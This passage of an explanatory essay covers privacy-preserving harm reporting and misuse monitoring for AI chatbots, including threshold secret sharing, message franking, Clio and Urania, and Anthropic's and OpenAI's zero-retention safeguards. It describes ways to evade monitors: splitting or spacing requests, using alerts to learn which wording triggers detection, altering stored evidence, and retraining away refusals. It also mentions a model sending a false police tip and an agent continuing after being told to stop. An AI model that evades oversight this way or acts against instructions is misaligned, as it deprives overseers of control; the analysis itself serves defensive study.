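Only the labels have to match, so the personal accounts can all be different. An investigator therefore gets ten descriptions of the problem rather than just a count of ten reports.

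Users have to trust that the two servers' operators don't work together. Even before a group reaches the threshold, the second server's operator can see how many reports share a tag. The operator can also see who sent them, unless a relay hides the senders' addresses.

Processing the reports is fast and cheap. With a threshold of 1,000, the second server processed a million reports in 20 seconds on one rented machine. Davidson and colleagues estimated the total cost for a million reports at about 47 cents.

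Apple used similar secret sharing in its 2021 plan to detect images of child abuse. All the shares came from one person's devices, so the threshold was a number of suspicious images rather than a number of people.

### FACTS: complaints about one message

In *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging*, Liu, Roche and colleagues (2021) introduced FACTS, a system for false rumours that people forward to each other. Once enough people complain about a message, the next complainer's app sends the platform the message and the identity of whoever first sent it. They reasoned that a high threshold for complaints should expose viral rumours, which reach thousands of people, while protecting leaks to journalists, which reach only a few.

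The server keeps a 12-megabyte table of 96 million bits, all initially 0. Each message corresponds to a random set of positions in the table, and only people who have received the message can work out which ones. Each user may change only certain positions. When a user complains about a message, their app finds a position in both sets and changes it from 0 to 1. The server can detect the change but can't determine which message it concerns.

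Complaints about other messages also change some of these positions. With a threshold of 100, a message has about 740 positions. After a million complaints across all messages, roughly 1% of the table is set to 1, including about eight of those 740. The system allows for this overlap, but the amount varies, so the threshold is approximate. In simulations, the number of complaints needed had a standard deviation of at most about 3.5%. The error matters more at low thresholds, and Liu and colleagues recommend FACTS for thresholds in the hundreds or higher.

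The server has to follow the rules, because a dishonest one could name an innocent person as a message's original sender. It also sees who complains and when. If Bob complains just after receiving a message from Alice, the server can guess which message he is complaining about. A later design, *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation* (2024), splits the counting between two servers and makes the threshold exact.

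FACTS depends on many people having the same message. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so 100 people who received the same bad advice may have 100 different texts.

### Allegation escrows

An allegation escrow holds an accusation until someone else accuses the same person. Callisto, a US non-profit, built one for sexual assault and harassment. It surveyed more than 200 people who had been assaulted at college, and most said reporting was not worth it unless they knew they were not the only victim. Accusations are also likely to match, because repeat offenders commit an estimated 90% of sexual assaults at US colleges.

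In the design Rajan and colleagues describe, a user identifies the perpetrator by an email address, phone number or social media page. A key server turns this into a random-looking number, much as in STAR, and the user's browser uses it to calculate one point on a line. A second accusation supplies the other point. The browser also encrypts the point so that only a lawyer outside Callisto can use it. Callisto's staff can never read an accusation, so a court order against Callisto would produce only encrypted text.

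Users have to trust the lawyer and the key server. Anyone who stole the server's key could test one name after another against the database, so Callisto splits the key between two machines with different administrators.

Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, divide the whole task among several independent organisations. At least half of them would have to collude to open an accusation early. Each accuser also chooses a threshold, which is the minimum number of accusations, including their own, that must open together. If three people accuse the same manager and choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens. If a fourth person then accuses the manager and chooses 3, the accusations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 open together, while the one with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

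The manager might file a false accusation against himself to find out whether anyone else has accused him. To discourage this, the system ties every accusation to a verified identity. It compares accusations only if they need the same number of further matches to open, so his false one would open along with the real ones and expose him. The drawbacks are that the organisations sometimes learn that accusations match before they open, and users can't always withdraw one. In tests with up to nine servers around the world, registering a user took tens of seconds, which is acceptable for something people do a few times a year.

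Rajan and colleagues doubt that people will trust a group of organisations when it is unclear which of them is accountable. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes another design, which also hides the identity of the accused and makes false accusations traceable.

The best evidence that people use such systems comes from an earlier version of Callisto, which required users to trust a single organisation. Arun and colleagues report that it served 13 universities with over 100,000 students. Victims who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. These figures come from Callisto itself, and people who looked for a reporting website were probably already more willing to report.

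### Why a threshold is not differential privacy

A threshold alone does not satisfy the definition of DP. Suppose nine people have filed the same report and the threshold is ten. Without a tenth person's report, the chance that the reports open is 0. With it, the chance is 1. The definition would then require

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which is possible only if δ is 1, and at that value DP promises nothing.

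STAR guarantees only that any label it reveals appeared on at least ten reports, a weaker protection called k-anonymity. An attacker who can guess a label and file nine false reports will therefore open the first real one. If no report opens, he learns that nobody has reported that problem.

Adding noise to the count, as in the medicine example, can make publishing a label differentially private. This doesn't work for the personal accounts, because a readable account reveals what a particular person wrote, and enough noise to hide that would make the account useless to an investigator. People who file sealed reports therefore have to agree in advance that someone may read them.

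### Confirming that a message is real

Staff who open ten reports still need to know whether the quoted messages are genuine. Message franking allows a platform to check this without storing the messages. Facebook developed it for encrypted chats on Messenger, where, according to Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), the company can't see a message unless a user reports it. A seminar abstract from the University of Oxford explains that the method uses two codes, one from the sender and one from Facebook. If Alice sends Bob a threat, it works like this:

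1. Alice's app calculates a code from the message and a new random key. It puts the key inside the encrypted message and attaches the code to the outside.
2. Facebook can't read the message, but it can see the code. It uses a secret key of its own to calculate a second code from the first, and forwards everything to Bob.
3. Bob's app decrypts the message and rejects it if Alice's code doesn't match.
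4. If Bob reports the threat, his app sends Facebook the message, Alice's random key and both codes. Facebook recalculates the codes and checks that they match.

Bob can't invent a message from Alice because he doesn't have Facebook's secret key. Facebook needs to keep only that key to be about as sure of the report as if it had stored the message. The drawback, as *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out, is that Alice can no longer deny to the moderator that she sent the message.

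Bob could still mislead the moderator by leaving messages out. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) addresses this with four counters per conversation, which record how many messages each person has sent and received. The platform stores these counters, but none of the text, and includes the current counts in its codes. If Bob reports Alice's third and fifth messages, the moderator can see that the fourth is missing.

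### Authenticating a chatbot's answers

An AI company could probably adapt franking to its chatbot, although this is an inference from the messaging systems, and their designers don't propose it. Franking would be simpler for a chatbot than on Messenger because the server already has the answer when the model writes it. The server would calculate a code from the prompt, the answer, the model version and the time, send the code to the user's app, and delete the conversation. If the user later reported the answer, the app would send back the conversation and the code for the company to check.

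This would confirm that the company's model wrote the answer and show the reviewer the exact model version, which most reporting forms don't collect. The code has to cover the prompt too. Otherwise, someone could ask for a list of dangerous myths about two medicines and report only the claim that they are safe together.

Parts of this already exist. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs its models' "thinking blocks", the reasoning they write before an answer, so that its systems can recognise them when a developer sends them back. Outsiders can't check where the blocks came from. If harm reports carried a similar signature, users would have to trust the company not to dismiss a genuine one as fake.

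A digital signature that anyone can check would prevent this. *AEX* (2026) proposes one that ties each request to a model's output. It does not prove that the answer is true, that a particular model wrote it or that the provider added no hidden instructions. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) go further by having both the user and the server sign a record of the user's whole account, including regenerated answers and deleted conversations. In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, this added 0.9% to the storage needed. They cite lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which the plaintiffs submitted complete chat records as evidence. Those records had no cryptographic protection, so their authenticity depended on such things as seized devices, later admissions or the assumption that nobody had altered the company's logs.

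Public signatures would make stolen conversations more damaging, because anyone who obtained a user's questions about HIV treatment could prove they were genuine. A code that only the company can check avoids this, but it would let the company deny that a genuine conversation took place. The choice depends on whether leaks or such denials are the greater risk to users.

Neither kind of code would help the woman who lost her savings to a fake bank message, because the fraudster copied the text out of the chatbot without the code.

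### Which AI harms count as the same?

Callisto can match accusations because two victims can name the same person. Complaints about a chatbot need another shared label, most obviously the model version plus a type of harm.

A broad label such as "version 4, dangerous medical advice" would combine unrelated problems. The first ten reports might concern ten different medicines, and opening them would not show that any one problem was common. Later reports with that label would open as soon as they arrived, so the threshold would protect hardly anyone.

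A narrow label has the opposite problem. If it contained the chatbot's exact words, almost no two reports would match. Naming the two medicines is a reasonable compromise, but if only five people report the advice, a threshold of ten keeps all five reports sealed. Even ten reports might not open if some people used brand names or had a different version of the model. STAR also changes its randomness server's key regularly. Reports made under different keys don't match, so five made before a change would never combine with five made after it.

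Labels that match easily are also easy to guess. If a company has 30 model versions and 20 types of harm, there are only 600 possible labels. A company that ran STAR's second server could request the random number for every label in advance, then open each report on arrival, even if no other report had the same label. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that STAR can't protect such a small set of values. Labels that name pairs of medicines can also be guessed, because 1,500 medicines form only about 1.1 million pairs. At the randomness server's measured speed, one processor could answer requests for all of them in about 15 minutes. As a safeguard, the randomness server could limit requests, or an independent organisation could collect the reports.

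Looser matching can group reports that have little in common. Suppose two reports match if they share at least two of three details: the medicines, the model version and the type of harm. Report A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C share only one detail. Arun and colleagues note that it is then unclear what it means for a group to reach its threshold, and they require exact matches. Callisto accepts a match on any one identifier, but an email address or phone number usually belongs to one person, whereas millions of people may use the same model version.

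A language model inside a TEE could group reports by meaning and release a group only once it contained ten reports. This would work even if the reports used brand names or different wording. Users would have to trust the hardware and trust the model to group reports correctly, since a grouping mistake could unseal someone's report too early.

### Reports that should not wait

Some reports need immediate attention. If parents find that a chatbot has encouraged their daughter to harm herself, the company should not wait for nine more families to complain. Staff can't sort sealed reports by urgency, so the form would have to ask whether anyone is in danger or has been seriously hurt, and send the report unsealed if so. The man who went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice should also be able to send his report unsealed, even if he thinks his case is unusual.

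Sealing also helps most chatbot users less than it helps victims of sexual misconduct. A student who accuses a professor may fear retaliation, and people are more likely to believe her if someone else accuses the same professor. A chatbot user is more likely to worry about strangers reading his medical questions. Similar complaints from other users don't make those questions any less private, and if the threshold is ten reports, the tenth exposes all of them.

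Employees who want to report their own employer's AI system may be the closest match to Callisto's users. A nurse who sees a hospital's software recommend unsafe doses might risk her job by complaining alone, and her colleagues could easily name the same hospital and software in their own reports. She would still need a way to report openly if a patient were in immediate danger.

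## Can AI providers detect misuse without keeping conversations?

A sealed report, like any other harm report, reaches the company only if somebody files it. A company that keeps central logs can look for misuse without waiting for a report, and can find misuse that only the misuser knows about.

Logs are most useful for finding misuse that nobody knew to look for at the time. A filter that checks each request as it arrives has only one chance to detect a fake bank message. With logs, staff who learn in March what a new fraud looks like can search February's conversations for it, find the accounts involved and see what else those accounts did. Logs also help reviewers check whether a harm report is genuine, and they provide evidence when a user appeals against a ban.

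How far back staff can look depends on how long the company keeps the logs. In its test logs, Anthropic found a false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. If the company had deleted those logs after 30 days, it would not have found the tip.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Keeping conversations doesn't have to mean that staff read them. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that summarises how people use Claude:

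1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and the system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations.
4. A model checks the summaries for private details that have slipped through, and analysts then browse what is left.

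Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Anthropic could not have identified those accounts from a summary alone, but it held the conversations and knew whose they were.

Clio relies on models following instructions and on a minimum cluster size to protect privacy, with no mathematical limit on what a summary can reveal about one person. Liu, Cohen, Ghazi and colleagues at Google added such a limit in *Urania* (COLM 2025). Their system forms the clusters with a differentially private algorithm. It then takes a few keywords from each conversation, counts them within each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with high enough counts. A language model writes the summary from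 those keywords alone. Because the model never receives the conversations, its summary has the same differential privacy guarantee as the keywords.

Urania's designers compared it with a simplified copy of Clio that had no DP. As ε fell, Urania's summaries covered fewer topics and became less specific. Yet a language model comparing pairs of summaries chose Urania's up to 70% of the time in one test, perhaps because common keywords produce concise summaries. This result is weak evidence about misuse detection, because a summary can read well and still omit a conversation that involves misuse.

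The researchers also simulated an attacker trying to work out whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.58 against the Clio-like system and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither system leaked much in this test, though only Urania has a guarantee against better attacks.

Small clusters suffer most from the noise, for the same reason that rare medical advice did. Suppose a system spends ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ on choosing keywords, and each user contributes one conversation with five keywords. The noise has to hide all five at once, so the publication threshold rises from 18.7 to

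T = 1 + 5 · ln(5/(2δ))/ε ≈ 98.

A keyword from 98 conversations would have an even chance of passing the threshold. The wording of a fraud script that appears in ten would almost certainly fail, and the clustering step would probably already have merged those ten conversations with thousands of ordinary business emails. A list of keywords from public sources avoids the threshold, but only for words that somebody thought to list. Clio also drops small clusters, but staff could lower its minimum cluster size for an investigation.

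Both systems start from conversations that the provider can already read. Google's TEE-based system, which Cheu and colleagues describe, does not require that access. An engineer could use it to estimate how many conversations contain a fake bank message, but the noisy total would not reveal which accounts they came from.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Some providers had promised business customers not to store their conversations. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards an approved customer's prompts and responses once the model has answered. Automated filters can still check each request while the model handles it, but they can't compare it with earlier requests.

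In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of why misuse is hard to detect without keeping conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may show that the person is preparing a cyberattack.

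A made-up example shows how much the comparison can help. Suppose a service has a million business accounts, and attackers use 100 of them. All 100 ask about weaknesses, remote access and detection tools in the same month. Among the other accounts, 1% ask about each subject that month, and asking about one doesn't change the chance of asking about another. A filter that flagged accounts asking about any of the three subjects would catch all 100 attacker accounts, along with about 30,000 innocent ones. Requiring all three subjects would still catch every attacker account but reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged to about one.

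Real questions aren't independent, however. If 1,000 accounts belong to security teams that ask about all three subjects as part of their work, only about one flag in 11 identifies an attacker. Someone then has to read the conversations, or at least know the customer, to tell attackers from defenders. An attacker can also divide the questions among three accounts or space them out over time. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, questions asked 40 days apart are never in its records together.

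The provider can make some comparisons without the full text. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so it could in principle notice that one account had set off several different warnings. But those results cover only what the classifiers were built to detect at the time. When staff learn of a new kind of attack, they can't run a new classifier on text that wasn't kept.

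### Anthropic requires 30 days of logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the rule, which now extends to their successors and also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems review the stored text by default. Customers who wanted ZDR could stay on older models.

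Nothing changed for people on consumer plans. Anthropic explained that it already kept their conversations.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular with companies and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. Anthropic still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

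Part of Anthropic's case concerns customers who are victims themselves. A thief who steals a bank's login details can use the bank's account to plan attacks, and each of his requests appears to come from a trusted customer. His requests stand out only when compared with a record of how the bank's employees normally use the model.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use the models. Their own rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or patient records, and a supplier that stores such material is another company they must audit and name in contracts.

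### OpenAI offers to watch without reading

A week after Anthropic's risk report, OpenAI announced a different answer to the same problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys that only the customer holds.
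2. Automated systems examine related conversations together and look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round a safeguard or an AI agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.
3. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

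Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review it, because US law requires the company to report such material.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that they had to compare conversations over time but disagreed about who should hold the evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, includes an analysis by Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research. He says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information, and that zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the work of investigation to the customer.

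That work can be considerable. If OpenAI suspends a hospital's account after a severe cyber alert, the hospital has to find the conversations that triggered the alert, work out whether an attacker or its own security team wrote them, and convince OpenAI, which can't read them itself, of its findings.

### Anthropic changes course

On 1 September, less than three months after its retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design that the company worked out with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological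 weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The systems send alerts straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

Customers choose each of these protections separately: their own storage, their own keys and review without any Anthropic staff. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data.

In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Its real-time filters still checked every request, but for these customers it gave up the 30-day record it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that they posed little risk for a few months, or feared losing them to OpenAI. Either way, the exception makes it harder to believe that the models are unsafe to offer without logs.

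### What the companies have released

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load the Safety Case into the software it already uses for other security alerts and then look up the conversations in its own storage. Abdullahi (2026) also writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that customers investigate the alerts internally.

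Pogorelec also describes an attack of the kind EFS is meant to catch. In September, Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one agent's task would have missed most of the plan.

OpenAI had promised to begin rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper. By late November, its developer documentation listed PSP as an option for ZDR customers and referred them to an appendix of the white paper, so the paper has evidently reached at least some customers. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), PSP is now half of a larger package called Private Intelligence, which OpenAI introduced at its developer conference on 29 September. The other half, Private Inference, runs the model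 on isolated hardware that hides the customer's data from OpenAI while it runs. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes it as an alpha version with no published price.

OpenAI's documentation also shows that the two companies' policies are more alike than they appeared in August. OpenAI keeps most business customers' conversations for up to 30 days by default, and it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. It can then impose one of two other arrangements, shown at the bottom of this table.

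| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are kept | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With the provider, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
| Anthropic's EFS with all options on | In the customer's cloud | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's default for developers | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its rules |
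| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | With OpenAI, encrypted | Automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Automated systems and OpenAI's staff |

Neither company gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate in these announcements and documents, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the new systems catch, or how many they miss because no Anthropic or OpenAI investigator reads the text.

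The companies could measure this without accessing customers' data. Testers could open an account, carry out 100 scripted attacks over several weeks and count how many produced an alert. They could run the same attacks against a system with full central logs and human investigators to see how much the privacy protection reduces detection. Customers could also count how many of their alerts turned out to be real.

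### The logs still exist

With EFS and PSP, someone other than the provider holds the logs. The Stack pointed out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A law firm that previously used a model under ZDR may now have to build an archive of privileged conversations it would rather not have. A hacker who breaks into the firm's cloud account could take the archive, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask a court for it.

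Monitoring software also has to read the text, so a customer that encrypts its conversations with its own key, such as a hospital, must let the provider's software use that key. EFS and PSP promise only that the provider's staff cannot read the conversations, which is weaker than promising that its systems cannot. The customer still gains some control, because it can record every access and withdraw the key. But the access records don't show what the software did with a file after opening it.

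A TEE could close part of that gap by proving which program read the text. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for this approach in his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He proposes combining encryption, isolated hardware and remote attestation so that safety checks don't need routine human access. He also lists problems that remain difficult, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a misuse detector has to change often, and customers have to trust each new version with their conversations.

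Separate storage may also make it harder to compare activity across accounts, as Anthropic originally wanted to do. Pogorelec writes that on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. If an attacker uses one account on each, Amazon might hold half of the pattern and Google the other half. Anthropic could still compare alerts from both, if it received them, but the alerts contain no text.

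Detectors may improve more slowly too. Anthropic has promised not to train its models or classifiers on the data in EFS. That protects customers, but Anthropic can't use a confirmed attack to improve its detectors unless the customer chooses to share it. Differentially private federated learning might help, with each customer's cloud taking the place of a phone. But a few thousand companies would be a small number of participants, and FP-Fed, the fingerprinting detector, lost a great deal of accuracy at ε = 1 even with 10,000.

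### When the customer is the misuser

EFS and PSP rely heavily on the customer, which works well when the customer is honest. If an employee of a bank uses Claude to plan a theft, or an outsider steals the bank's credentials, the bank wants to know and has the authority to act. Its security team can also recognise a legitimate test more easily than someone at Anthropic could.

Suppose the fraudster registers a company, obtains one of these arrangements and has the model write his fake bank messages. The alert about his fraud goes to his own inbox. He can ignore it, or use it to learn which wording triggers the detector. The evidence is stored in his cloud account, where he may be able to delete or alter it.

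OpenAI would have some protection, because it receives the category and severity of the alert and can close the account on that basis, but that is very little evidence. A severe fraud alert might come from a fraudster or from a bank that uses the model to write examples for staff training, and only the customer can show which. An honest customer has a strong reason to share its records when it appeals, so a refusal would be suspicious, though a law firm might have good reasons to refuse.

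For severe risks, OpenAI can impose Safety Retention, under which its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag from then on. OpenAI commits in its documentation to notifying the customer in writing beforehand. A legitimate business deserves that notice, but a fraudster who receives it can stop and open another account, and he still has the conversations from before the notice.

Anthropic has said that EFS alerts go directly to the customer, but it did not explain in its announcement whether it also receives a copy. It still applies real-time filters and enforcement rules to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement, and customers have to qualify for EFS. Screening customers is probably more effective than monitoring at keeping out a fraudster with a newly registered company. It is less effective against a real company that turns to fraud, or one that resells access to thousands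 of users the provider never deals with directly.

The provider could at least detect tampering. It sees every request when the model answers, so it could keep a short digital fingerprint of each conversation and delete the text. If the customer later altered or removed a record, the fingerprints would no longer match. Messenger uses similar codes to check reported messages. Neither company has described such a check in its announcement, and it would show only that a record had been altered or removed, not what it originally said.

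### Consumer chats and the Character.AI sale

The new systems don't cover ordinary consumer accounts, so providers still use central logs to detect misuse by most individuals. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls don't apply to Free, Go, Plus or Pro users of ChatGPT, Axios reported, and Anthropic keeps conversations from its own consumer plans. The man who asked about two medicines almost certainly used a consumer account, as do many small-time fraudsters.

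Those logs can outlast the company that made promises about them. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. A buyer might want its users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

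In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company stated that the service would continue and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The new owner would therefore hold what adults had confided to a chatbot, in some cases over years.

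A 30-day limit would have left a buyer with far fewer conversations. But a companion chatbot is useful partly because it remembers past conversations, so its users may want the company to keep chats that a business customer would want deleted. Stored chats can also help people a company has harmed. In earlier lawsuits against Character.AI's owner, plaintiffs used complete chat records as evidence. Records kept only on users' devices could have provided the same evidence without giving a buyer everyone else's chats, provided the devices survived and the court accepted the copies as genuine.

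### Models that run without a provider

None of these arrangements covers a model that the fraudster runs himself. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The prompts and responses then stay on the fraudster's computer. The developer has no logs to search, no filter on the requests and no account to close. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, he can often undo that with further training.

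Running a model locally also gives honest users the strongest privacy. Someone who asks a local model about HIV treatment doesn't have to trust a retention policy, a TEE or a future buyer of the provider. A law requiring local models to report on their users would take away that privacy, and a fraudster could remove the reporting code anyway.

Some oversight is still possible without monitoring conversations. Developers can test a model before release, when they can still decide to withhold it, and websites that distribute models can remove those built for abuse. The largest models need expensive servers, which many people rent. A cloud company knows who pays for its servers and can respond to complaints, even if it never looks at what customers run.

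Once a model has written its text, detection depends on the people and companies who encounter the result. A bank may notice an unusual transfer, and an email service may notice nearly identical messages sent to thousands of customers. WhatsApp's Scam Alert checks a stranger's message on the recipient's phone, and the check is the same whether a person, a commercial chatbot or a local model wrote it. These defences work only for misuse that reaches somebody else. If a person uses a local model to plan an attack and tells no one, there may be nothing to detect until the attack begins.
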